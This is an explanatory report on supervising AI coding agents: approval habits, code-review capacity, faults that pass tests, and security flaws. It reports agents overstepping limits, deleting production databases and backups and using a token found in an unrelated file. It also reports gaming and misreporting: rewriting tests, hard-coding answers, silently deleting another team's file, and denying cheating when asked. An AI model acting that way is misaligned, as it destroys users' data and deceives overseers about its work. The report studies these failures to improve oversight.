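Experienced users may approve fewer actions because they have found a better way to supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined records of Claude Code use from late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

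Anthropic's interpretation is that users change strategy as they gain experience, from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but so are other explanations. A person who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing approval, so interruptions would probably rise when approvals disappear even if nobody watched more closely. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The analysis covered only people who had signed up since September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was an extremely heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

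The most common reason these users interrupted the agent, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by the agent being slow or doing too much, at 17%. None of the common reasons that Anthropic lists was a dangerous action. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 34% of developers had intervened because of a risky command, about half as many as had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task. Experienced users may have the skill to notice when work goes in the wrong direction and still miss a harmful command.

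Interrupting also takes time, and a deletion may need only one command. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers working with an agent on 33 real issues in projects they knew. The developers followed the agent live for 84% of their prompts and stopped it early in 11%. Yet one agent ran tests nobody had requested and deleted the log the developer was reading. Another damaged the programming environment with a long series of commands, and the developer had to abandon the issue.

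Working in small steps seemed to help developers in one study. Those who gave the agent one part of an issue at a time resolved 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who handed over the whole issue at once. But the developers chose their own approach, and those who worked in steps also sent more prompts and more often read the existing code themselves, so the stepwise approach may not explain the whole difference. Most of the developers were new to the tool, and the study used a 2024 model far weaker than current ones, so the size of the gap probably no longer applies. A pause after each step still gives a supervisor a chance to correct the agent without watching it continuously.

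On this evidence, the same person can be skilled at steering an agent and complacent about its actions. Researchers could find out how common this is by planting a dangerous action in the sessions of experienced users who auto-approve actions, and counting how many interrupt in time. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers measured only whether people refused a request they were shown.

### Two deleted databases

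On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Grigorev wrote as alexeyondata, describes how the agent destroyed a different system, a platform for online courses.

The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources such as servers and databases. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. Grigorev had changed computers and left this file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of the existing resources and began to create them again. He noticed a surprisingly long list of new resources, stopped the agent, and then told it to delete only the duplicates.

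Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. He didn't notice when the agent replaced the current file with the old one. The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This seemed logical to him, so he let it continue. But the old file listed the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform's servers, its database with two and a half years of student work, and the automatic backups.

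Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The mistake created the duplicates, but a person could still have prevented the deletion. Grigorev had correctly interrupted the agent earlier that evening because he knew the systems already existed and the long list looked wrong. To object to the second command, he needed to know which state file Terraform was using and that `destroy` removes everything in it. Terraform normally lists what it will destroy and waits for confirmation, but the command ran with automatic approval. If he had seen that list, he would only have needed to recognise the name of his own database.

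Amazon found a copy of the database that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours later. In another incident that spring, the person in charge might have misjudged even a clear request for approval. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that an agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, with a single request to the hosting company, Railway. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage.

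The agent had run into a login problem during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting and recreating a storage volume. It used a token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. According to the founder's account, quoted by The Daily WTF, the company had created the token to manage web domains and had "no idea" that it could also delete volumes. A request to delete a volume would have alarmed most developers, but one who believed the token worked only for domains could have expected the command to fail harmlessly.

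A token limited to domains would have prevented the deletion, and an undo period would have made it much less serious. Customers could already reverse a deletion made in Railway's dashboard within 48 hours, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports on Railway's blog that the company recovered the data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour period for deletions by programs.

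### Alternatives to constant requests

**Restricted access** protects data even when a person approves the wrong command. The shop could give its agent a test copy of the database and no password for the live one. A sandbox goes further by running the agent in a closed environment. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Restricting access also takes expertise, since a developer has to find out what each password or token can do, but they can do this once, without an agent waiting for an answer.

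**Reversible actions** limit the damage from mistakes that aren't caught. After the deletion, Grigorev added protection against deleting the database and stored backups outside Terraform's control. He had not fully tested whether he could restore his backups before, so an automatic process now restores one each night and checks that the database works. An undo period can't reverse the leak of a password or customer list, so access to secrets still needs to be restricted.

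When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability. About 35% mentioned seeing what the agent was doing and why, and 34% mentioned limits on it. Only 19% mentioned ways to contain or undo mistakes, although being able to undo them would have helped in both incidents.

**Check-ins at milestones** replace many small requests with a few larger ones. In the shop, the agent could pause after the price calculation and again before it changes the database. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers, most of them very experienced, and 11 preferred this arrangement. In the larger survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. The agent works unchecked between milestones, so this arrangement relies on the first two safeguards.

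Hedwig, a coding agent built by Shukla and colleagues, **adapts its autonomy to risk** by learning when to ask the developer. It first applies the developer's fixed rules, such as never editing the settings of the live system. It then scores each remaining action using 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the system it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar changes. Depending on the score, Hedwig goes ahead silently, goes ahead with a short note, or waits for the developer. Five approvals of changes to a minor file make it less likely to ask about that file, while three refusals elsewhere make it more cautious there.

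The researchers tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with simulated developers. For a cautious developer, an AI judge marked 4 of the 11 changes as needing a check-in. Hedwig asked six times and covered all four, while Claude Code, with the same preferences in an instruction file, asked twice and missed two of them. For a permissive developer, the judge marked no changes as needing a check-in, but Hedwig still asked four times. The test covered changes to files, not commands like the one that destroyed Grigorev's database.

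Learning from approvals could also go wrong if people approve without reading. Hedwig might treat those approvals as a sign of trust and ask for approval even less often. It does record how carefully developers review changes, and its fixed rules never loosen, but the simulated developers were either cautious or permissive, and none were inattentive.

**Automatic checks** like the one in Claude Code aren't subject to fatigue, but they also make mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what users wanted, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems. In the shop, someone would still have to find out which database `DATABASE_URL`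 refers to before the agent runs the command.

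## How much agent-written code people can review

When the agent opens a pull request for the discount codes, somebody has to read it. Most developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues thought line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. Whether a particular team can keep up depends on how much code arrives, how fast its reviewers read, and how many hours they have.

### What a reviewer does with a diff

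Suppose the change to the price calculation is 200 lines long. The reviewer reads the description to learn what the change is for, then looks at the list of files. A change to the tax tables would be unexpected, so the reviewer would have reason to stop and ask about it.

The reviewer next reads the central lines of the change and soon has to look at code outside the diff. The new code calls `code.is_valid()`, so the reviewer opens the file that defines it to see whether it checks the expiry date. They also search for other code that uses the price calculation, since that code will now receive a different amount. They read the tests, perhaps work out the $23.00 order by hand, and try the checkout. Then they comment on particular lines and decide whether to approve the change. If they send it back, they have to read it again after the fix.

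Reviewers spend much of this time reading code that isn't in the diff, which is why unfamiliar code takes longer to review. A developer who wrote the refund code already knows that it adds up listed prices, but a newcomer has to find and understand that code before judging the same 200 lines.

Agent-written code can be unfamiliar to everyone. A reviewer can normally ask the author why the code rounds a total at the end, but someone supervising an agent may not know, because they didn't make that decision. *Agentic Code Review* (2026), an essay by a developer who maintains open-source projects, points out that the agent's reasoning is usually thrown away once the diff exists, so the reviewer has to work out what the code was meant to do before judging whether it does it. The essay suggests having the agent record what it was trying to do and which options it ruled out. Reviewers could then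 avoid some of the guessing, although they would still have to compare the record with the code.

Many other developers have the same complaint. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used AI models to sort 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads by their claims about review, then built a causal theory from the results by hand. According to these accounts, missing intent makes review slower, more tiring, and less effective even when the reviewer tries hard. The theory describes what practitioners believe, and the researchers warn that their sources over-represent vocal early adopters and companies with something to sell.

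### The arithmetic of capacity

If *a* lines arrive each day and a reviewer reads *r* lines an hour for *h* hours a day, the review load is:

load = a / (r × h)

At a load of 1, the reviewer just keeps up. Above 1, either the backlog grows or the team merges code that nobody has read.

Suppose agents write 2,000 lines a day and one reviewer reads 300 lines an hour for three hours a day. The reviewer can read at most 900 lines, or 45% of the code, so the load is 2.2 times what they can review. The backlog grows by 1,100 lines a day and reaches 5,500 after five working days. Clearing it would take the reviewer more than six days, even if no new code arrived.

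The rate of 300 lines an hour is an assumption. Interest in reading speed goes back to formal code inspection, which Michael Fagan described at IBM in 1976. Inspectors worked in structured meetings with assigned roles, so their pace is a poor guide to how fast one person reads a pull request today. Speed also varies a lot with the code. A reviewer can check 300 lines of renamed variables in minutes, while 300 lines that divide a discount among refunded items could take all afternoon.

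Three hours a day is probably a high estimate of the time developers spend on review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at Microsoft in July and August 2026, all of whom had recently commented on code. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, or about 1.2 to 2 hours a day. Few developers seem to want more. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time reviewing, which is less than three hours in a 40-hour week.

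Repeated review adds to the load. If the reviewer sends back a quarter of the lines after each reading and rereads those lines in full, the 2,000 new lines require 2,000 + 500 + 125 and so on, or about 2,667 lines of reading. In general, sending back a share *p* after each reading multiplies the load by 1/(1 − *p*).

| Case | Lines to read each day | Lines the reviewer can read | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
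| The example above | 2,000 | 900 | 2.2 |
| A quarter goes back after each reading | 2,667 | 900 | 3.0 |
| The reviewer has 1.2 to 2 hours a day | 2,000 | 360 to 600 | 3.3 to 5.6 |
| The reviewer reads twice as fast | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1.1 |

If the reviewer sends back a quarter of the code at each review, only 675 lines a day are accepted, about a third of what arrives. Rereading adds less work if the reviewer checks only the lines that changed, though a fix in one place can break something elsewhere. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. If every round took equally long, that alone would raise the load in the example from 2.2 to 2.5.

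In theory, reading twice as fast would nearly solve the problem. Practitioners in the study by Agarwal, Miller and colleagues said the most common reaction to a high load was to read faster, by which they meant skimming. Some instead spent more of the day on review, which they found draining. Both reactions probably affect which faults a reviewer notices, a question for the next section.

### What has happened to review load

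*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change merged by a person contained 105.9% more significant lines than a year earlier. Developers also produced 51% more changes per month, and Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth to agents. If the two averages describe the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as many lines. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

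The increase has been smaller elsewhere. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a study in which the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton followed 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. At firms that used coding agents, the volume of code rose by up to 30% and review time rose by 49%, according to *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (Cross, 2026). Formal requests for changes nearly doubled from a baseline of 13%. Review time in data like this often includes waiting, so people didn't necessarily spend 49% more hours reading.

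An earlier version of the Harvard paper found that pull requests had not become larger and that firms were not completing significantly more of their planned work. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated summary, takes this as a sign that the drafts were worse. If so, hiring more reviewers would address the wrong cause. That interpretation is reasonable, but the study is observational, and firms that tightened their approval rules after outages would also show more requests for changes.

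Companies that sell review tools tend to report much larger effects. Figures from Faros AI show a 441.5% rise in review time, compared with 49% in the Harvard study. *Agentic Code Review* cites the Faros figure but warns about the firm's commercial interest. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey sponsored by another vendor, in which 45% of 377 engineers and managers called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The vendors may be measuring different firms or defining review time differently, but the Harvard figure seems the safer guide to a typical company.

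It isn't clear that people have responded by reading less. On GitHub, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that the share of agent-written pull requests merged with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to around 14% in early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only human reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as the author. The researchers give this as an example of how a defensible choice can reverse a finding.

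### Who pays for the review

Agents make code easy to submit but leave the work of checking it to someone else. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners with review experience, many of them from open-source projects, where a stranger can submit a pull request and never follow up. Nearly 78% said the number of pull requests needing review had increased since AI-authored ones became common in their projects.

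Many reviewers now make the submitter do some of the work first. About two-thirds of respondents required AI-authored changes to pass the automated tests before they would read them, and 57% wanted a clear description of each change's purpose. About 42% looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Respondents were most likely to postpone or skip a pull request if its description was vague (65%), if it was very large and not divided into parts (51%), or if it changed behaviour without adding tests (51%).

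Respondents also said how likely they were to accept eight types of change without further explanation, assuming that the tests passed. For tidying described as not changing the program's behaviour, 52% were likely to accept a person's version and 20% an AI's. The figures were 86% and 74% for simple cleanup, and 8% and 5% for security-sensitive code. The gaps may overstate the effect of AI authorship, because the AI version of the question always came second and mentioned the lack of a *human* explanation.

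An experiment at Microsoft found no such penalty when a person had merely used AI. For *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs, in October and November 2025, giving 1,788 reviews. For each piece, the researchers randomly described the author as a Level 1 (junior) or Principal engineer, and as having used AI or not.

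The AI label made no detectable difference to any of the ratings. Its estimated effect on ratings of the author's competence was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.06. But engineers rated identical code about 0.15 standard deviations higher when a Principal had supposedly written it, and rated the author's competence 0.18 higher. Senior reviewers showed the same bias as junior ones.

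These effects are small, and the seniority label didn't change how many comments people left, so it may have affected their opinion of the code more than their review of it. The experiment also compared two ranks that were far apart. The AI result may not extend to other workplaces, since nearly 98% of the participants used AI to write code themselves. The researchers also didn't check whether everyone had noticed the label. The AI result is compatible with the survey by Rahman and colleagues because the experiment concerned a human author who used AI as a tool, while the survey respondents were judging code that an AI had largely produced, perhaps with nobody able to explain it.

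The seniority result is the bigger problem for a team with more code than it can review. A reviewer with 45 minutes left and two pull requests waiting may well read the junior developer's closely and skim the senior's, even if an agent wrote both.

### Smaller changes and better explanations

Splitting a change into smaller ones can reduce rereading, though the total number of lines stays the same. If a reviewer finds a fault in the refund code, they may have to reread all 800 lines of the discount work when it arrives as one pull request, but only 200 when it arrives as four equal ones. A reviewer can also keep a small change in mind more easily and hand parts of the work to different colleagues.

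The disadvantage of splitting up a change is that someone still has to check how the parts fit together, for example that the price calculation and the refund record agree to the cent. This requires a person who knows both parts, usually a more senior developer, and takes time that the line count doesn't reflect. Small changes can also wait longer in total. If each piece builds on the one before and the reviewer looks at pull requests once a day, four pieces take at least four days.

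Requiring a clear explanation should help the reviewer read faster, but it gives the supervisor more work. The supervisor must read the agent's code to explain it, so two people read the same 2,000 lines. This is worthwhile if the supervisor catches the obvious faults first and the reviewer sends fewer changes back. It also shifts work from the reviewer, who is often senior, to whoever asked for the code. The developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated this kind of shift among the most helpful strategies, along with organisational support and resources for review. Those who used AI to help with review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume. Later sections cover how well review agents work.

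### Reading in proportion to risk

At a load of 2.2, people will leave at least 55% of the code unread, and the team can choose which parts. It could read every change that affects payments and let changes to the help page's wording through after automatic checks.

Meta has automated this choice with a system called RADAR, which first checks where a change came from. One of Meta's coding agents works from prewritten prompts for particular jobs, such as removing unused code. RADAR can merge changes made with one of these prompts only if, over the previous 60 days, the prompt's changes caused no incidents in the live product and few were reversed. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Changes from prompts on an approved list qualify if they are among the safest 50%, and those from other prompts if they are among the safest 20%. By default, a change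 written by a person must be among the safest 5%. An AI reviewer then reads the code, and the change goes to a human if any step finds a problem. Code that falls under financial reporting law always goes to a human.

By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and developers later reversed them at a third of the rate. This suggests that Meta can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause serious trouble. It doesn't show that RADAR reviews as well as people do, since it was designed to pick the safest changes. The paper says little about slower kinds of harm, such as duplicated code that makes later work harder.

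Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause an incident. If the flagged changes were of average size, our reviewer could read them in 40 minutes. Reading a random 45% of the changes would take the full three hours and catch only about 45% of the dangerous ones. Risky changes are probably longer and harder to review than average, so the score would save less time than this example suggests.

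Reading by risk also leaves people with the hardest code. Suppose automatic checks handle 60% of the shop's 2,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, the remaining 800 give a load of 0.9, and the reviewer keeps up. If the reviewer can read these harder lines at only 150 an hour, the load is 1.8 and the backlog grows again.

Senior engineers also have to set up the scheme and keep it current, for example by moving changes to how the shop stores prices into the group that people review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues conclude from practitioners' accounts that review policies shorten waiting times if they require human approval only for important changes, and lengthen them if they require it for everything. They present this as a claim for future studies to test.

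### Sign-off by senior engineers

Some organisations consider requiring a senior engineer to approve certain changes. In March 2026, several news outlets reported that Amazon had adopted such a rule for AI-assisted code, but Amazon denies having done so.

Amazon's shopping site had several outages, including one on 2 March that reportedly lost it 120,000 orders and one on 5 March that reportedly lost it 6.3 million. Afterwards, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the Financial Times had seen two versions of a document prepared for an internal meeting. The first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but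 this was removed from the second.

Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon does seem to have tightened review in another way. NDTV, citing internal documents seen by Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Their engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal tool and pass automatic reliability checks. An Amazon spokesperson told Canadian Occupational Safety (*Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for every AI-assisted change. Both accounts can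 be true, because the reported reset covers every change to those systems, whoever or whatever wrote it.

The senior review time a team needs depends on which changes a senior engineer must approve. Suppose five developers each produce 2,000 lines a day with agents, and one senior engineer has three hours a day for review. Approving everything would take 11 times the hours available. If the senior engineer approves only changes to critical systems, and these make up a tenth of the lines, the work would take 1.1 times the hours available. If two people must read each of those lines, as in Amazon's reported reset, the team needs nearly seven hours of reading a day for the critical changes alone.

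Another weakness of a rule based on the author's rank is that it assumes a senior engineer's pull request needs less checking. If agents write the code for both senior and junior engineers, the senior engineer's experience helps only if they used it to direct the agent and read the result. A rule based on which system the code changes at least sends the reviewer to the code where a mistake would do the most damage.

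Limited review time can also delay the engineer who submits the code. A junior engineer interviewed for the Harvard study could produce changes quickly, but only one senior engineer was allowed to approve them and could look at them about once a week. More hours of senior review would shorten that wait, but going from one hour a day to three would take ten hours a week from designing the system, helping colleagues and writing the specifications that might have prevented some of the faults.

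## Errors that look right and pass the tests

More review time helps only if the reviewer notices the faults in the code they read. Some faults are easy to spot, such as a change to the tax tables in a pull request about discounts. Others are in tidy code that passes its tests, and a reviewer can read every line without noticing them.

### A discount that ends a day early

The longer request for discount codes told the agent to check that a code "has not expired". Suppose the agent wrote this function, along with a test:

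```
def has_expired(expires, today):
    return today >= expires

def test_has_expired():
    expires = date(2026, 11, 30)
    assert not has_expired(expires, today=date(2026, 11, 29))
    assert has_expired(expires, today=date(2026, 11, 30))
    assert has_expired(expires, today=date(2026, 12, 1))
```

A test fails if the condition in any of its `assert` lines is false. All three conditions are true here, so the test passes. The discount works on 29 November and stops working on the 30th.

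But the shop's emails say "10% off until 30 November", and customers take that to include 30 November. In 2026 that date is Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days of the year for online shops, and the checkout will reject the code all day.

To notice this, a reviewer has to know whether the shop's expiry date is the last day a code works or the first day it doesn't. The shop manager knows, but probably won't read the code. An experienced programmer knows that faults often occur at the boundary between cases, so they may look for a test of 30 November. They will find one and feel reassured, even though the agent wrote the wrong expected result. The reviewer has to ask the manager or look at the email, since reading the diff more slowly doesn't help.

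*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes harder examples in a small test of AI reviewers. One function calls for aircraft maintenance only when a plane has reached its limits for both flying hours and flight cycles, although either limit should be enough. Another charges a single tax rate on all income instead of a different rate for each band. Many people could spot the tax fault from general knowledge, but the maintenance function looks fine to anyone who hasn't worked in aviation. The AI reviewers' success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending partly on how specialised the rule was.

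### Why an agent's tests agree with its code

In the expiry example, the agent misread the request and based both the code and the test on that misreading. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a correlated failure. A second agent can write the tests, but this helps less if that agent reads the first one's code or explanation and picks up the same misunderstanding. Two agents that run on the same model may also misread the request in the same way, even if neither sees the other's work.

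In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five AI models write programs for standard exercises, kept the faulty programs, and had models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code caught 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently of it. The researchers left out the most obvious faults and used mostly small models, so today's best agents probably catch more. The difference is still a good reason to have tests written before the code.

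*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) counted individual tests instead of faults. When models wrote tests from buggy code, only 2.98% of the tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one. Many of the others accepted the buggy behaviour as correct.

Writing the tests first doesn't solve the problem either. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that develops its code against tests it wrote itself. In most of its failures, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's. A supervisor can reduce this risk by supplying a few expected results worked out by hand, like the $23.00 order in the discount request. Those results don't depend on how the agent interprets the rest of the request.

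Tests can also miss a case even when nobody misunderstood it. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) describes a program that keeps two lists, A and B, and sometimes has to copy one over the other. The AI-written code tried to do this with `A = B`. In Python, that makes A a second name for the list B instead of copying it, so a later change to one also changes the other. The correct line is `A = B[:]`.

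The faulty program passed all 16 of the selected AI-generated tests but failed 4 of the 8 reference tests. The fault appears only when a test copies a list, changes either the copy or the original, and then reads the other, and none of the 16 did this. An experienced Python programmer might recognise the mistake immediately, but the shop manager, who could have caught the expiry fault, would have almost no chance of spotting this one.

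### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent may also get its tests to pass without solving the problem. In the shop example, it could rewrite a failing test, or write code that returns 2,300 cents whenever the basket matches the example in the request. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

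Three kinds of behaviour count as cheating in the test: tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. It finished without reporting the deletion, which a diff would not have shown.

The ranking is more useful than the percentages, which a team shouldn't expect to see in its own work because a scenario has to give the agent some opportunity to cheat. A team that switches to a cheaper model may need to inspect changed tests much more carefully, even if the new model comes from the same company.

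Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). Most of the five models that took its hacking tests would not admit to cheating when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the same tests, gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, out of 475 runs each. Hacking tests reward finding a way around obstacles, so models may cheat less on ordinary coding tasks, such as adding a discount box to a web page.

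### How many faults get through

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the agents' changes are wrong, and that the tests catch 70% of the wrong changes and pass all the correct ones. Out of 1,000 changes, 200 are wrong and the tests catch 140 of them. The other 60 pass along with the 800 correct changes, so about 7% of the 860 passing changes are wrong.

A reviewer who catches half of those 60 lets 30 through, which is 3% of all changes. Some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee, and a reviewer who does so might catch only a tenth of the 60 and let 54 through, or 5.4% of all changes.

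In general, if a share *w* of changes is wrong, tests catch a share *t* of those, and the reviewer catches a share *r* of what remains, then:

faulty changes accepted = w × (1 − t) × (1 − r)

| Changes that are wrong | Tests catch | Reviewer catches | Passing changes that are wrong | Faulty changes accepted, as a share of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 50% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 7.0% | 5.4% |
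| 10% | 70% | 10% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 14% | 50% | 17.7% | 8.6% |

Halving the share of wrong changes, perhaps through more precise requests, helps slightly more here than replacing the careless reviewer with the careful one. The last row uses the 14% that Konstantinou and colleagues measured for tests written after faulty code. With tests that weak, even the careful reviewer accepts more faults than the careless one did with good tests.

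The share of faults that the reviewer catches is the hardest to estimate because it counts only faults that have already passed the tests, and these are likely to be the least obvious. A reviewer who finds half of all faults in untested code may find far fewer than half of these.

There is some evidence on how often passing changes are wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real software issues with tests that agents' solutions must pass. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that 2,682 of 14,446 passing solutions (18.6%) failed a stronger set of tests, well above the illustrative 7%.

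The true share of wrong solutions may be much lower. The team rechecked a sample of 60 solutions that the stronger tests had rejected and found that 8 were correct. For the other 52, an AI model classified the behaviour that the stronger test checked as required by the original issue in 6 cases, not required in 32 and unclear in 14. Two of the team's three members belong to a project with its own AI reviewer.

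The stronger tests missed faults too, since 3 of 30 solutions that passed both sets were wrong. The 18.6% mixes real faults with disagreements about what the issue asked for, like the one over the shop's expiry date. Tests can also reject good work, so the assumption that correct changes always pass is a simplification. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in a pull request are often written to validate one particular change, so they may reject a different but equally valid solution.

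### Changes that pass but that maintainers would reject

A change can also work and still be unacceptable to the people who have to maintain it. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench issues without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

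That estimate allows for inconsistency among the maintainers. When METR gave the maintainers 47 human-written solutions that the projects had merged years earlier, they accepted only 68%. They rejected AI-written solutions for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or failing to fix the issue, so the rejected half includes code that worked.

The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to comments. METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, and newer agents may well do better. The result does show that a reviewer still has several other things to judge after the tests pass.

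Newer agents still miss faults in their own work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 requests from real projects. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent was not told the results. Each request built on the code as the agent had left it.

The agents completed an average of 95% of requests when they handled them one at a time. If each of 20 requests has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. In the experiment, agents got through 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test. A larger share of chains, 51%, ended with working code because the agents sometimes repaired earlier faults.

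Requests that built on broken code failed about twice as often as those that built on working code. The agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of a fault. When the agents received an outside message that a request had failed and had one chance to fix it, they completed 59% of chains, up from 51%. The benchmark involves no human reviewers, so it doesn't measure how many of the faults a person would have caught, but the results suggest that checking the first piece of a long task is more useful than checking the last.

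### Security faults

Most tests check what the software does for an ordinary customer. A test for the shop might enter the discount code SAVE10 and confirm that the price falls. That test still passes if the program has an injection flaw, meaning that it inserts whatever the customer types straight into a database instruction. An attacker can then type an instruction of their own and read or delete the shop's data.

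*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) found that the recurring weaknesses in 675 security-related pull requests by agents included injection flaws, path traversal and inefficient text-matching patterns. Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, and inefficient text-matching patterns can make a program very slow on certain inputs.

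Agents also copy security faults from the code around them. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed a section of code from real C and C++ projects and had agents rewrite it. In these languages, a program can read or write beyond the memory set aside for it unless the programmer adds a check. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary check and one where it didn't.

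Across five models, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when similar existing code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The average gap was only 7.8 points for web applications that didn't depend on the neighbouring code. Telling the agents to be careful with existing code reduced their copying of insecure code but didn't stop it.

The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the fault. They identified the problem in 69.9% of cases when the researchers asked them to review their insecure code. They pointed to similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases when asked instead to explain their choice.

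When an agent copies a security flaw from the surrounding code, a reviewer can easily miss it because matching that code is normally a sign of good work. To catch it, the reviewer needs to know enough about security to see that both the old and new code are wrong. Whoever fixes the new code should also fix the old code, or the next agent may copy the flaw again.

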